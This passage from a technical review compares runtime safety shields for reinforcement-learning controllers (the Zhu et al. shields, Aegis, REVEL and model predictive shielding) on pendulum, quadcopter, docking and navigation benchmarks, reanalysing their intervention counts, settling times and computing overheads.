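The shield replaced one action in every 53. If all the interventions fell in the 371 failing runs, the verified program was in control for about 2.5 seconds of each. From the counts alone, the share of runs with at least one intervention could be anywhere from 37.1% to 100%.

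The repeated crossings help to explain why one correction was rarely enough for the oscillator. Its network could bring the output back below the threshold but not keep it there, whereas the quadcopter's network could usually finish a run after a single correction.

The shield added 21.31% to the running time, more than twice the next-highest figure in the main results. Zhu and colleagues' explanation, the large number of interventions, is doubtful. Because the shield checks every step anyway, interventions on 1.87% of the steps would add less than 2% to the total checking time even if each one doubled the time for its step's check. The pendulum results also count against it, because the shield with 40,542 interventions had an overhead of 7.82% and the one with 65 had 9.65%.

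The oscillator's large polynomial and small network better explain its higher overhead. A degree-4 polynomial in its 18 variables can have 7,315 terms, compared with 15 for the pendulum, whose network had hidden layers of the same size. The eight-car platoon's polynomial can have 4,845 terms, but its overhead was only 6.05%. The platoon's network has roughly six times as many connections as the oscillator's, so the check is a smaller share of the total work.

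### The 74% that were "effective"

Zhu and colleagues judged 74% of the oscillator interventions effective, meaning that they prevented an unsafe decision by the network. The remaining interventions, about 24,400, were seven times as many as all the interventions on the other fourteen systems combined.

They trace these overrides to the search that produces the verified program. For each state *s* in a simulated run, the search gives a candidate program *P* a score that depends on how closely it imitates the network π:

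$$d(s) = \begin{cases} -(P(s) - \pi(s))^2 & \text{if } s \text{ is safe} \\ -\text{MAX} & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe} \end{cases}$$

MAX is a large constant, and the search looks for the program with the highest total. Suppose MAX is 1,000. A program that differs from the network by 0.1 at each of 5,000 steps loses 50 points for the difference and another 1,000 if it enters an unsafe state once. A program that differs by 0.4 at every step loses 800 points, so it scores better if it avoids the unsafe state.

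When the network is often unsafe, a program that closely imitates it is often unsafe too, so the search finds a program that behaves quite differently. The invariant is a region in which this program is safe, and it may exclude states that the network passes through safely. The shield overrides the network in those states too.

This account is plausible, but Zhu and colleagues report no test of it, such as a second synthesis with a smaller penalty. The shape of the invariant is another possible cause. The oscillator's program had a single branch, so one degree-4 polynomial had to describe the whole region in 18 dimensions. In the degree test, higher degrees reduced interventions on all three systems. For the oscillator, though, a degree-8 polynomial could have more than 1.5 million terms, twice as many as in the platoon synthesis that timed out.

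The figure of 74% is also hard to check, because Zhu and colleagues don't define the test behind it. They say that they examined the unsafe runs of the network without a shield, but the interventions happened in runs with one. Three tests would fit the word "effective":

- **The network's next state would have been unsafe.** This is unlikely if the network acts only on the oscillator, because a single action would take many steps to pass through the filter and could not change the output at the next step.
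- **The intervention fell in a run that the network alone would have lost.** This fits the remark about unsafe runs best. The 371 failing runs would then average about 187 effective interventions each, and the remaining 24,400 would lie in runs that needed no help. But this test would count every override in a failing run as effective, including any at moments when the network had the system under control.
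- **The network would have failed if left alone from that moment.** This comes closest to what Shi and colleagues later called a necessary intervention, and it requires a separate simulation for each override.

Each failing run guarantees at least one necessary intervention, but those guaranteed interventions make up only 0.4% of the total, so they provide almost no check on the 74% figure. Shi and colleagues' results can't confirm it either, because their experiments included neither the oscillator nor any of the seven systems with zero interventions.

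### How hard each shield had to work

On the seven systems with no interventions, the shield's verified program never took over from the network during the simulations. If one of those programs had contained a sign error that pushed the system towards danger, the published counts would have been the same. The evidence that these shields would work when needed comes entirely from the proofs.

The rule of three can compare the evidence for the shields if it counts only dangerous runs, those in which the network would have failed without a shield. Assuming the same start states with and without the shield, the oscillator's shield prevented failure in all 371 dangerous runs, so its chance of failing in such a run is at most about 3/371, or 0.8%, with 95% confidence. The four-car platoon had only 8 dangerous runs, too few for the approximation to work well, but the exact formula gives a limit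 of 31%. The seven systems with no interventions had no dangerous runs, so no limit can be calculated for them.

The oscillator is therefore the most demanding simulated test of a shield in the main results. It mainly tests whether the shield's code behaves as proved, because the proof and the simulation use the same model. It is also an unusual test, since few engineers would deploy a network that fails in 37% of its runs. Zhu and colleagues used larger networks when they altered the pendulum, the cart-pole and the road, but report none for the oscillator. A better-trained network might have needed far fewer corrections.

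Long corrections also limit what a zero count can rule out. One of the seven systems could have interventions in up to 0.3% of its runs under the rule of three. If each of those runs needed 253 overrides, the average for the oscillator's failing runs, the system's per-step intervention rate would be 0.015%, about four times the quadcopter's rate. Dividing 3 by the five million simulated steps would give a limit of 0.00006%, which is far too low because the steps within a run are not independent.

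Averages across benchmarks depend heavily on whether they include a system like the oscillator. Its 93,703 interventions are about 25 times the 2019 method's total on all eight of Shi and colleagues' systems. Adding the oscillator as a ninth system would raise that method's reported average from 473 to more than 10,000.

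## Obstacle avoidance with a shield active during training

In nearly all the tests so far, the network finished training before anyone added a shield. A shield can also run from the first step of training, which keeps the system safe while the network makes its worst mistakes. The intervention count then means something different, because every override changes the data the network learns from. A network trained this way may need few interventions because it is safe, or because it has learned to avoid both the obstacle and the goal.

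### A verified program that follows the network

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents a training method called REVEL. Its runtime rule resembles that of the Zhu et al. shield, but it uses a worst-case model, which gives a set of possible next states instead of just one. The shield accepts the network's action only if the whole set lies in the invariant. The verified program is piecewise linear, with one linear formula for each part of the state space.

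The user supplies a first verified program by hand, and REVEL then repeats three steps:

1. Train a network to copy the current verified program.
2. Improve the network by reinforcement learning while the shield stays on and unchanged.
3. Synthesize a new verified program, with a new invariant, that imitates the improved network.

In the third step, the algorithm splits one region of the state space in two and fits a formula to the network's behaviour on each side. It keeps the split if the new program imitates the network more closely than the old one. To keep each formula safe, it finds a range around the current coefficients in which every controller is safe. If an adjustment takes the coefficients outside this range, the algorithm moves them back inside.

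The proof uses upper and lower limits on each state variable to enclose every reachable state. In the experiments it covers a fixed number of time steps, whereas the 2019 invariants cover unlimited time. REVEL never has to verify the network, which leading tools couldn't do within half an hour for any network from these benchmarks.

Updating the shield should also help the network learn. When the shield overrides the network, the action doesn't depend on the network's weights, so that step provides no information about how to adjust them. Under simplifying assumptions, Anderson and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the training signal grows at most in proportion to the probability of an override. Frequent overrides can therefore slow or misdirect learning.

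"Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration" compares REVEL with a version that keeps its first shield throughout training and with two learners that have no shield. These are deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) with a penalty for violations, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to hold violations below a set limit. Training runs lasted 100,000 to 400,000 steps, and REVEL synthesized five new shields in each.

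| Benchmark | Violations per run, DDPG | Violations per run, CPO | REVEL network training | REVEL shield synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 1,900 s | 5,315 s |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 954 s | 9,401 s |
| Road, two dimensions | 113.4 | 70.8 | 1,015 s | 19,492 s |
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 962 s | 12,793 s |
| Noisy road, two dimensions | 107.4 | 0 | 935 s | 25,514 s |
| Obstacle beside the route | 12.4 | 1.0 | 4,332 s | 27,818 s |
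| Obstacle on the route | 96 | 118.6 | 4,365 s | 21,661 s |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 1,292 s | 113 s |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 1,097 s | 56 s |
| Loop around an obstacle | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 4,361 s | 15,892 s |

Each unshielded learner broke the safety limits on eight of the ten benchmarks. Anderson and colleagues report control performance only as curves of cost during training. By their count, REVEL matched or beat DDPG on seven benchmarks. It beat CPO on four and did slightly worse on two. It beat the fixed shield on four, by a wide margin on the noisy road and the mountain car.

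Shield synthesis took up an average of 71% of the training time across all ten benchmarks. The average rises to 87% without the pendulum and cruise control, whose simple safety limits made synthesis quick. For the obstacle beside the route, the five shields took almost eight hours to synthesize, or more than an hour and a half each.

The paper doesn't report how often any of the shields intervened. The only hint is a plot of the paths around the obstacle. The path under the fixed shield bends sharply where the shield took over, while REVEL's path is smooth.

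### Planning a way past the obstacle

In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) counted interventions for REVEL and for two shields that work differently. One is model predictive shielding, which Bastani tested on a cart-pole. It switches to a safe backup policy whenever a simulation shows that this policy couldn't recover from the network's next action. For a vehicle near an obstacle, the backup policy usually brakes.

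Braking is safe but doesn't help the vehicle reach its goal. Dynamic model predictive shielding keeps the same test but replaces the braking with a short search. From the current state $s_0$, a planner looks for the sequence of actions that maximizes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i R(s_i, a_i) + \gamma^n Q(s_n, a_n)$$

*R* is the reward at each step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Q* is the learning algorithm's estimate of the total reward after the last planned step. The planner considers only states from which the backup policy could still recover. The shield carries out the first action of the best plan, or uses the backup policy if the planner finds none.

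Each time the shield overrides the network, the learning algorithm stores the rejected action with a large penalty and the shield's action with the reward it earned. The network can therefore learn from how the planner avoids the obstacle.

Banerjee and colleagues prove a bound on the reward lost through these replacement actions. If the planner can search without limit, the bound shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^n$ as the planning horizon *n* grows. This helps little at the five-step horizon they used, because $\gamma^5$ is still 0.95 for a typical γ of 0.99. A better version of the bound also shrinks with the error in *Q*, so the quality of that estimate probably matters more. In a test on one of the hardest tasks, planning five steps ahead did much better than planning one, and planning nine ended at the same performance as planning five.

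Five of the thirteen benchmarks have static environments and are adapted from earlier work. The other eight have moving obstacles. In the gate tasks, a circular wall with a small opening rotates around the goal, and the versions have one wall, two walls or two thicker walls. Each task with moving obstacles has one version with a vehicle that can accelerate in any direction and another with a vehicle that steers by driving its two wheels separately.

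The figures below are averages over five training runs, each tested for ten episodes after training with the shield still on. Episodes last at most 500 steps but end early if the vehicle reaches the goal. The rates in brackets divide interventions per episode by 500, so they are the lowest possible per-step rates.

| Moving-obstacle task | Interventions per episode, dynamic | Interventions per episode, plain | Return, dynamic | Return, plain |
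|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles, any direction | 9.3 (1.9%) | 144.1 (28.8%) | 13.2 | −1.3 |
| One gate, any direction | 0.1 (0.02%) | 0.2 (0.04%) | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two gates, any direction | 4.5 (0.9%) | 28.3 (5.7%) | 12.7 | 11.5 |
| Two thick gates, any direction | 24.2 (4.8%) | 239.8 (48.0%) | 13.0 | −0.9 |
| Moving obstacles, two wheels | 105.2 (21.0%) | 144.9 (29.0%) | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| One gate, two wheels | 3.1 (0.6%) | 7.4 (1.5%) | 11.5 | 11.4 |
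| Two gates, two wheels | 5.5 (1.1%) | 52.5 (10.5%) | 13.1 | 10.9 |
| Two thick gates, two wheels | 18.4 (3.7%) | 106.2 (21.2%) | 13.0 | 8.5 |

Banerjee and colleagues report averages of 24.7 interventions per episode for the dynamic shield and 124.1 for the plain one, but the rows of their table average 21.3 and 90.4. Their headline claim of 76% fewer interventions matches the row averages; the stated averages would give 80%. Based on the row averages, the dynamic shield replaced at least 4.3% of actions and the plain shield at least 18.1%. Both rates are more than a thousand times the 0.0037% in the original quadcopter test, although these networks, unlike the quadcopter's, were trained with their shields.

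The learners without a shield had negative returns on all eight tasks. Banerjee and colleagues explain that the penalties for collisions taught the learners to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles.

REVEL needs a worst-case model, which is hard to write for moving obstacles, so it was tested only on the five static tasks. On those tasks, neither the plain nor the dynamic shield intervened in the final tests.

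| Static task | Step limit | REVEL interventions per episode | Return, REVEL | Return, dynamic | Return, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle beside the route | 200 | 4.0 (2.0%) | −41.6 | 32.7 | 8.6 |
| Obstacle on the route | 200 | 33.8 (16.9%) | 9.3 | 20.2 | −1.8 |
| Mountain car | 999 | 4.0 (0.4%) | 11.4 | 81.2 | 85.1 |
| Road | 100 | 0.8 (0.8%) | 9.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Road, two dimensions | 100 | 0.0 (0%) | 11.2 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

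REVEL's results vary widely between training runs. For the obstacle beside the route, the standard deviation of interventions per episode over the five runs is 8.0, twice the average. One run with 20 interventions per episode and four runs with none would give these figures. The 2020 experiments used different reward functions, so the poor returns here don't directly contradict the earlier results.

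REVEL's shield is a stored program, so the computer only has to evaluate its formulas and invariant while the system runs. Plain model predictive shielding stores a backup policy but no invariant, and runs a simulation at every step. Dynamic model predictive shielding adds a planner, which took about 0.4 seconds for each overridden step in unoptimized code. Both predictive shields need an exact model of how the system and its obstacles move.

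*Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (Pflueger and Everett, 2025) uses a shield that has no stored description of what is unsafe. The shield accepts an action if a planner can find a way back from the next state to the present one. This works when unsafe states, such as a crash, are irreversible. If the planner finds no way back, the shield gets another action from the network, and after several failures it ends the training episode.

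They measured permissiveness directly by having a vehicle take random actions among fifteen obstacles, in 300,000 runs of ten steps. The shield never accepted an unsafe action. With a strict tolerance for what counts as a return, it blocked 264,064 safe actions, about 9% of all steps. Doubling the tolerance cut this almost tenfold, to 27,974, or about 1%, with the vehicle still acting at random.

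### Frequent overrides and low reward

Plain model predictive shielding does worst on the two thick gates, with the highest intervention count and a return below zero, because the vehicle gets stuck in a loop. The network steers straight for the goal, and the shield calculates that the vehicle couldn't stop before the wall, so it brakes or backs away. At the next step the vehicle is in almost the same place, and the network outputs almost the same action. The loop can end only when the opening comes round at the right moment or the network's behaviour changes.

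Banerjee and colleagues found that the plain shield's interventions increased during training in many cases. As the network explores less, it heads for the goal more directly and meets the wall more often. By the end of training, most vehicles in these cases never got past the first gate. The backup policy had kept them from exploring the space beyond it, so the network had little chance to learn what to do there. Under the dynamic shield, interventions fell steadily as the network learned from the planner's actions, although some vehicles also got stuck between the gates early in training.

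Frequent overrides and low reward don't always appear together. With moving obstacles, the plain shield intervened about 145 times per episode on both vehicles, but the return was −1.3 for one and 6.3 for the other. On the static task with the obstacle on the route, the plain shield never intervened, yet the return was −1.8, compared with 33.0 for the unshielded CPO learner. This would happen if the vehicle stayed well away from the obstacle and never reached the goal.

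### Networks tested with the shield switched off

These counts don't show how the networks would behave without their shields. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) provide the main evidence on that in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, where "run time assurance" is another name for this kind of shield. They trained 880 networks to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, using ten random seeds for each set-up, and tested every network 100 times with the shield and 100 times without it.

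In the docking task, the spacecraft must approach another craft while obeying a speed limit that drops as it gets closer. The table covers the two-dimensional version and one learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). One shield compares the next state with a stored safe region, while the other simulates a backup controller. A penalty means the network lost reward for each violation or, if it trained with a shield, for each intervention.

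| Shield | Training | Interventions per run | Docked, shield on | Docked, shield off | Violations per run, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored region | No shield, no penalty | 269 | 60% | 47% | 132 |
| Stored region | No shield, penalty | 1.0 | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Stored region | Shield, no penalty | 242 | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Stored region | Shield, penalty | 1.1 | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Simulated backup | No shield, no penalty | 191 | 73% | 27% | 144 |
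| Simulated backup | No shield, penalty | 0.6 | 91% | 93% | 1.0 |
| Simulated backup | Shield, no penalty | 137 | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Simulated backup | Shield, penalty | 108 | 73% | 46% | 148 |

Hamilton and colleagues call a network dependent if its return and success drop significantly when the shield is off. They conclude that networks sometimes become dependent, that this varies with the random seed, and that penalties make it less likely. The clearest case is the network trained with the simulated backup and no penalty, whose docking rate fell from 92% to 34% without the shield.

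The drop alone doesn't prove that training with a shield caused it. Networks trained without the shield also fell, from 73% to 27% in the same test, because the shield had been correcting a weak controller. A fairer comparison uses networks that had a penalty and differed only in whether a shield was on during training, and tests both without one. With the simulated backup, networks trained with the shield had 148 violations per run, and those trained without it had one. With the stored region, both had about one.

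The docking rates are also noisy. Networks trained without the shield docked 68% of the time in one batch and 93% in the other, with the same penalty and the shield off, so the shield can't explain the difference. The violation counts are more reliable, since they stayed close to one per run in both batches.

The size of the penalty may explain why the two shields differ. Each intervention carried a penalty of 0.001, and exceeding the speed limit carried one of at least 0.1. Judging by the returns, the stored-region shield seems to have let the spacecraft exceed the limit slightly before it intervened, so the network received the larger penalty too. Under the simulated backup, the penalties for 108 interventions totaled about 0.1, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

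On the pendulum, the results are detailed enough to recover something that the earlier benchmarks left open, the number of runs with at least one intervention. The pendulum had to stay within 1 radian (57°) of upright for 200 steps, and the shield simulated a simple backup controller. If $I_r$ is the number of interventions in run *r*, then the total *I* and the number *R* of runs with an intervention satisfy

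$$R \;\ge\; \frac{I^2}{\sum_r I_r^2}$$

The published average and standard deviation per run give the total and the sum of squares. The following figures are for soft actor-critic (SAC), the study's other learning algorithm, and cover 1,000 test runs for each kind of training.

| Training | Interventions | Per-step rate | Runs with an intervention | Failing runs, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
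| No shield | 294 | 0.147% | at least 142 | 0 |
| Shield, no penalty | 37 | 0.019% | at least 24 | 1 |
| Shield, penalty | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Shield, corrected actions | 3 | 0.0015% | 3 | 0 |

The networks trained without a shield never failed on their own, but the shield still overrode them in at least 14% of runs. Nearly all of these overrides must have been unnecessary. The backup controller is probably the cause, because it responds to the pendulum's lean but ignores its motion. The shield blocks any action from which this controller couldn't recover, even if the network could. Training with the shield reduced the overrides to 37 or fewer, so these networks had learned to stay in states where the shield doesn't override them.

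In the last row, the learning algorithm recorded the shield's action in place of the network's whenever the shield intervened. This worked with SAC but worked badly with PPO. The PPO networks depended on the shield more than any others on this benchmark, needing about 28 interventions in each 200-step run, or 14% of steps. Every run reached the end with the shield on, but with it off the pendulum left the safe range after 65 steps on average.

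In three-dimensional docking, PPO networks trained with the simulated backup and a penalty had one intervention in 1,000 shielded runs, but averaged 1.2 violations per run with the shield off. This discrepancy is unexplained. A shielded run without interventions is the same as an unshielded one, so the shield and the violation count can't have used the same limits.

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and has very low override counts, but its test without the shield measures something else. The study trained networks with a shield to control a pendulum, a cart-pole and a quadcopter moving in a vertical plane. Each network chose an action and how long to hold it, up to about 0.4 seconds on the pendulum and 0.32 seconds on the other two systems. The network lost 100 points of reward for each override.

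The SAC networks triggered no interventions in the tests, and the best cart-pole network from another algorithm triggered interventions in 0.04% of its decisions. The second algorithm's figures come from the best version saved during training. Further training could lead to sustained interventions when the reward for long holding times was high.

Haroon and colleagues report that the networks could hold their actions 1.27 to 1.84 times as long with the shield as without it, and controlled the systems better. They seem to have trained new networks without the shield and its penalty for this comparison. If so, the result shows that the shield helped training, but not how the finished networks would behave with it switched off.

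## What the shield costs in control performance and computing time

Measuring how much a shield worsens control performance requires the settling times of the network alone, the shielded network and the verified program, but few published tests report all three.

### The 2019 settling times

*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* does not include results for the network without its shield. The table covers the eight systems on which the shield intervened.

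| System | Shielded network | Program alone | Program ÷ shielded network | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-car platoon | 7.6 | 9.6 | 1.26 | 0.008 |
| Pendulum, 23° limit | 44.2 | 58.6 | 1.33 | 0.065 |
| Quadcopter | 7.2 | 9.8 | 1.36 | 0.185 |
| 8-car platoon | 38.5 | 55.4 | 1.44 | 1.08 |
| Oscillator | 693.5 | 1,135.3 | 1.64 | 93.7 |
| Lane keeping | 375.3 | 643.5 | 1.71 | 0.064 |
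| Cart-pole | 681.3 | 1,912.6 | 2.81 | 1.80 |
| Self-driving | 145.9 | 513.6 | 3.52 | 0.236 |

The shielded network settled every system sooner than the program did. Zhu and colleagues cite the cart-pole, the self-driving car and the oscillator as examples of a gap of "a factor of two or more", but the oscillator's factor is only 1.64. Data-centre cooling, where the shield never intervened, would have been a better example, with a factor of 2.75.

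The program has its own safety proof, so an engineer could deploy it without the network. On the cart-pole, this would add 1,231 steps, or about 12 seconds, to the time needed to settle the system. On the four-car platoon, it would add two steps, or 0.02 seconds. Hardly anyone would train and run a neural network to save so little time.

The ratios don't show how much the shield reduces control performance. The published figures would fit a cart-pole network that settled in 300 steps on its own, in which case the shield more than doubled its settling time, or one that settled in 680, in which case the shield didn't slow it.

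The shield's effects on control performance and computing time are known only for the seven systems without interventions. The shield changed no action on these systems, so control performance stayed the same. The program took 3% longer than the bare network on the DC motor, 5% longer on the glucose model, 70% longer on the satellite and 175% longer on data-centre cooling.

For some of the other systems, the intervention counts give an upper limit on how many runs the shield could have slowed. The shield intervened in at most 0.8% of runs on the four-car platoon and at most 6.5% on the pendulum and in lane keeping. The other runs went exactly as they would have without a shield. The average settling time could still rise if the few affected runs took very long to settle.

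If the neural network tips the quadcopter over, the run has no settling time. The experimenter can leave such runs out of the network's average or assign them some large number, and the shield's measured effect on settling time depends on that choice.

### The Aegis measurement

Shi and colleagues made all three measurements. Averaged over their eight systems, the networks alone needed 13.3 steps to reach a steady state, the networks with Aegis shields needed 23.6, and the linear controllers inside those shields needed 25.1 on their own. The share of the network's advantage that the shield gave up is

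$$\frac{S_{\text{network with shield}} - S_{\text{network alone}}}{S_{\text{controller alone}} - S_{\text{network alone}}} = \frac{23.6 - 13.3}{25.1 - 13.3} \approx 0.87$$

The network alone was almost twice as fast as the linear controller. With the shield it was only 6% faster.

An 87% loss is hard to reconcile with so few interventions. Aegis averaged 313 in 5,000,000 steps, or 0.006% of all actions. If the settling times come from the same kind of test, 1,000 runs took 10,300 extra steps to settle, or about 33 per intervention. The counts for the individual systems also imply that at most about 30% of runs had an intervention, so those runs would have settled at least 35 steps later on average, although a typical unshielded run settled in only 13.

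The timing of the interventions is probably part of the explanation. Most of them should fall before the system has settled, and settling time includes only those steps. The networks alone took about 13,300 steps per 1,000 runs to settle. The 313 interventions are equal to 2.4% of that number, about 400 times their share of all steps.

The Aegis rule may also replace the actions that make a network fast. A network can beat the linear controller only by giving different commands, and Aegis replaces the ones that differ most. The Zhu et al. shield doesn't compare commands, so it doesn't replace any for being different.

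Shi and colleagues discuss only the averages, which also hide differences between the systems. The two cart-poles account for 1,823 of the 2,503 interventions on the eight systems. If they also account for the whole delay, each settled about 41 steps later with the shield. If instead every system settled 10.3 steps later, each of the 17 interventions on the four-car platoon would have added about 600 steps, or six seconds of simulated driving. So either the delay was very uneven across systems or the settling times come from a different test.

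Some of the apparent loss may come from which runs were averaged. On average, 79 of 1,000 unshielded runs failed. If the 13.3-step average covers only the runs that settled, while the 23.6-step average also includes the runs that the shield rescued, then rescued runs of about 144 steps each would explain the whole increase, even if the shield slowed no other run. A rescued run starts in a difficult state, so 144 steps is believable, at least for a cart-pole. Shi and colleagues don't say how they counted runs that never settled.

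They explain this by the "no free lunch" theorem, which they take to mean that more safety means less stability. But the theorem is about search algorithms, which all perform equally well on average across all possible problems, so it doesn't imply that a shield must slow down a particular drone.

The two papers also seem to measure settling differently. The Aegis tests include two pendulums, two cart-poles and two cars. For that mix of systems, the shielded networks' settling times from 2019 would average about 220 steps, nine times the 23.6 that Shi and colleagues report. The smaller cart-pole network in the Aegis tests is probably the one from 2019, and its 681 steps alone would bring an average over eight systems to at least about 85. Neither team states how close to the target a system must be to count as settled, and a looser definition in the later tests could explain the gap.

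The estimate of 33 steps per intervention therefore doesn't carry over to the 2019 shields. At that rate, the oscillator's 94 interventions per run would have added about 3,100 steps. Despite long stretches of override, the shielded network settled the oscillator in 694 steps, 39% faster than the program.

Shi and colleagues want a permissive shield mainly because they argue that unnecessary interventions make a system less stable. But they discuss settling times only for Aegis, not for the 2019 method that intervened 1.5 times as often, so there is no evidence that Aegis also lost less performance.

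### Reward on a pendulum and a quadrotor

Settling time doesn't measure how smoothly a controller works or how much effort it uses, but reward can include both. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared the reward of networks with and without several kinds of shield on a pendulum and a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors.

Their pendulum is one metre long and weighs one kilogram. Their quadrotor flies only in a vertical plane, but its state has six variables (two positions, two velocities, a tilt angle and its rate of change), compared with two in the quadcopter benchmark from 2019. Small random forces push it around. As in REVEL, the shield accepts the network's action only if every possible next state lies in an invariant. All the methods use the same invariant and differ only in what happens to an unsafe action:

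- **Random replacement** picks any safe action at random.
- **Controller replacement** uses the action of a backup controller, much as the verified program does in the 2019 shield.
- **Projection** picks the safe action closest to the network's.
- **Masking** lets the network choose only from the safe actions in the first place.

The researchers used five learning algorithms and trained ten networks for each setup. The shield was active throughout training, so the results combine its effect on learning with its effect on the finished controller.

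On the pendulum, most shields had little effect on reward. Average reward per step was about −0.07 without a shield and mostly between −0.06 and −0.15 with one, where zero is the best possible. After training, most shields intervened in at most 1% of steps. The exceptions combined projection with PPO and recorded the shield's action as if the network had chosen it. Reward then fell to −1.14, with 76% of actions altered. When PPO chose from a fixed list of actions, reward fell to −0.52, with 28% altered. PPO assumes that its training data come from the current network, and the shield's actions don't. Hamilton and colleagues had similar trouble on their pendulum when they used PPO and recorded the corrected actions.

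The methods differ more clearly on the quadrotor. The table gives the average reward over 30 test episodes, with the share of altered actions in brackets. TD3 is a later variant of the DDPG algorithm. The networks in the table received no penalty for interventions and learned from their own actions rather than the shield's.

| Learning algorithm | No shield | Random replacement | Controller replacement | Projection |
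|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.26 (5%) | −0.25 (26%) |
| SAC | −0.88 | −0.15 (5%) | −0.21 (17%) | −0.20 (52%) |
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.39 (23%) | −0.27 (27%) | −0.31 (47%) |
| PPO, fixed list of actions | −0.11 | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (41%) | −0.34 (46%) |

The printed reward formula can only give values between 0 and 1. The negative values in the results would make sense if the researchers subtracted 1, making 0 a perfect score and −1 the worst possible.

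In the first three rows the shield greatly raised the reward, but these rows are weak evidence of how much a shield reduces control performance. The unshielded networks had violation rates of 94% to 96%, so they probably spent nearly the whole episode in unsafe states, and almost any shield would improve on that. The rows are also hard to reconcile with the training results, in which unshielded TD3 converged faster than the other unshielded algorithms. Perhaps the simulation restarted the drone after each violation during training but not in the final test, though this is a guess.

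In the last row, the unshielded networks never broke the safety limits, so the comparison can show how much a shield lowers the reward when the network doesn't need it. Random replacement lowered the reward by 0.02, well within the noise. Controller replacement and projection each lowered it by 0.23, which is too much to be noise given standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.14 over 30 episodes. But every set-up used newly trained networks, so part of the drop may come from worse learning rather than from overrides during the test.

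Penalizing each intervention during training recovered much of the lost reward. With the penalty, the last row's reward was −0.11 for random replacement, the same as without a shield, and −0.19 for controller replacement, whose intervention rate fell from 41% to 1%. For PPO with continuous actions, the penalty cut the intervention rate of controller replacement from 27% to 8%, but the reward fell from −0.27 to −0.31.

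Krasowski and colleagues observe that a lower intervention rate often goes with a higher reward. This pattern holds between random replacement and projection, but not between projection and controller replacement. Projection altered three times as many actions as controller replacement did with SAC and five times as many with TD3, yet the rewards were practically equal.

The likely reason is that projection makes many small corrections. It moves the action only as far as safety requires, which tends to leave the drone at the edge of the invariant. Few safe actions remain at the next step, so the shield often has to correct the network again. A backup controller may replace the network's action with a very different one, which reduces performance more each time but can bring the drone further back inside the invariant.

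Counting interventions gives a slight change in action the same weight as a complete reversal. Aegis never makes slight changes, because it overrides only when the difference exceeds its threshold λ. Each of its interventions may therefore hurt performance more than usual, which would explain some of the 33 steps per intervention.

The backup action can also reduce control performance far more than it did on the quadrotor, as in the navigation tasks where braking kept vehicles from ever reaching the goal.

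### Running time and memory

The Zhu et al. shield increased running time on the fifteen systems by 2.03% (DC motor) to 21.31% (oscillator), with a median of 5.23%. Zhu and colleagues describe the overhead as "less than a few percent", which is somewhat generous, since it was above 5% on eight of the fifteen systems.

This percentage should shrink as the network grows, but the evidence is mixed. The networks in the tests with changed environments have about 18 times as many connections between the hidden layers as those in the original cart-pole and self-driving tests. With these larger networks, the overhead fell from 5.62% to 2.91% on the cart-pole but rose from 4.66% to 8.42% on the self-driving car. The added obstacle may have led to a more complicated polynomial. Network size may also matter less than expected if most of the time per step goes into calling the network software and simulating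 the car. Each figure appears to come from a single measurement, so differences of a few percentage points may be noise. The invariant's degree also matters, since the degree-8 shield for the car had an overhead of 26.85%.

Shi and colleagues measured the extra time and memory for both designs on one computer:

| System | Time, 2019 method | Time, Aegis | Memory, 2019 method | Memory, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
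| Quadcopter | 1.38 s | 0.60 s | 1.98 MB | 0.53 MB |
| Pendulum, 1.0 m | 2.07 s | 0.71 s | 4.05 MB | 0.76 MB |
| Pendulum, 1.5 m | 2.45 s | 1.12 s | 6.70 MB | 0.76 MB |
| Cart-pole, smaller network | 2.81 s | 1.31 s | 1.49 MB | 0.58 MB |
| Cart-pole, larger network | 1.93 s | 1.48 s | 1.48 MB | 0.79 MB |
| Self-driving, 2.0 m | 2.45 s | 1.82 s | 3.13 MB | 0.57 MB |
| Self-driving, 1.5 m | 3.48 s | 1.04 s | 4.76 MB | 0.55 MB |
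| 4-car platoon | 5.47 s | 2.16 s | 3.13 MB | 2.28 MB |
| Average | 2.76 s | 1.28 s | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB |

Aegis was faster and used less memory on every system, by average factors of 2.2 for time and 3.9 for memory. The speedup ranged from 1.3 times on the larger cart-pole network to 3.3 times on the narrower road.

Shi and colleagues don't state how many steps these times cover, but the two versions of their paper allow a rough estimate. Dividing the quadcopter times in seconds by the percentages in the 2024 version gives an unshielded running time of 11.4 seconds for the 2019 method and 11.3 for Aegis, so the two versions agree. Over all 5,000,000 steps, that would be 2.3 microseconds per step, which is very little for a neural network and a simulator. Over one run of 5,000 steps, it would be 2.3 milliseconds per step, which is far more believable.

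On that reading, the 2019 shields added 0.55 milliseconds per step on average and the Aegis shields 0.26, or about 5.5% and 2.6% of the 10 milliseconds the controller has for each step. The slowest, the 2019 shield for the platoon, used 11%.

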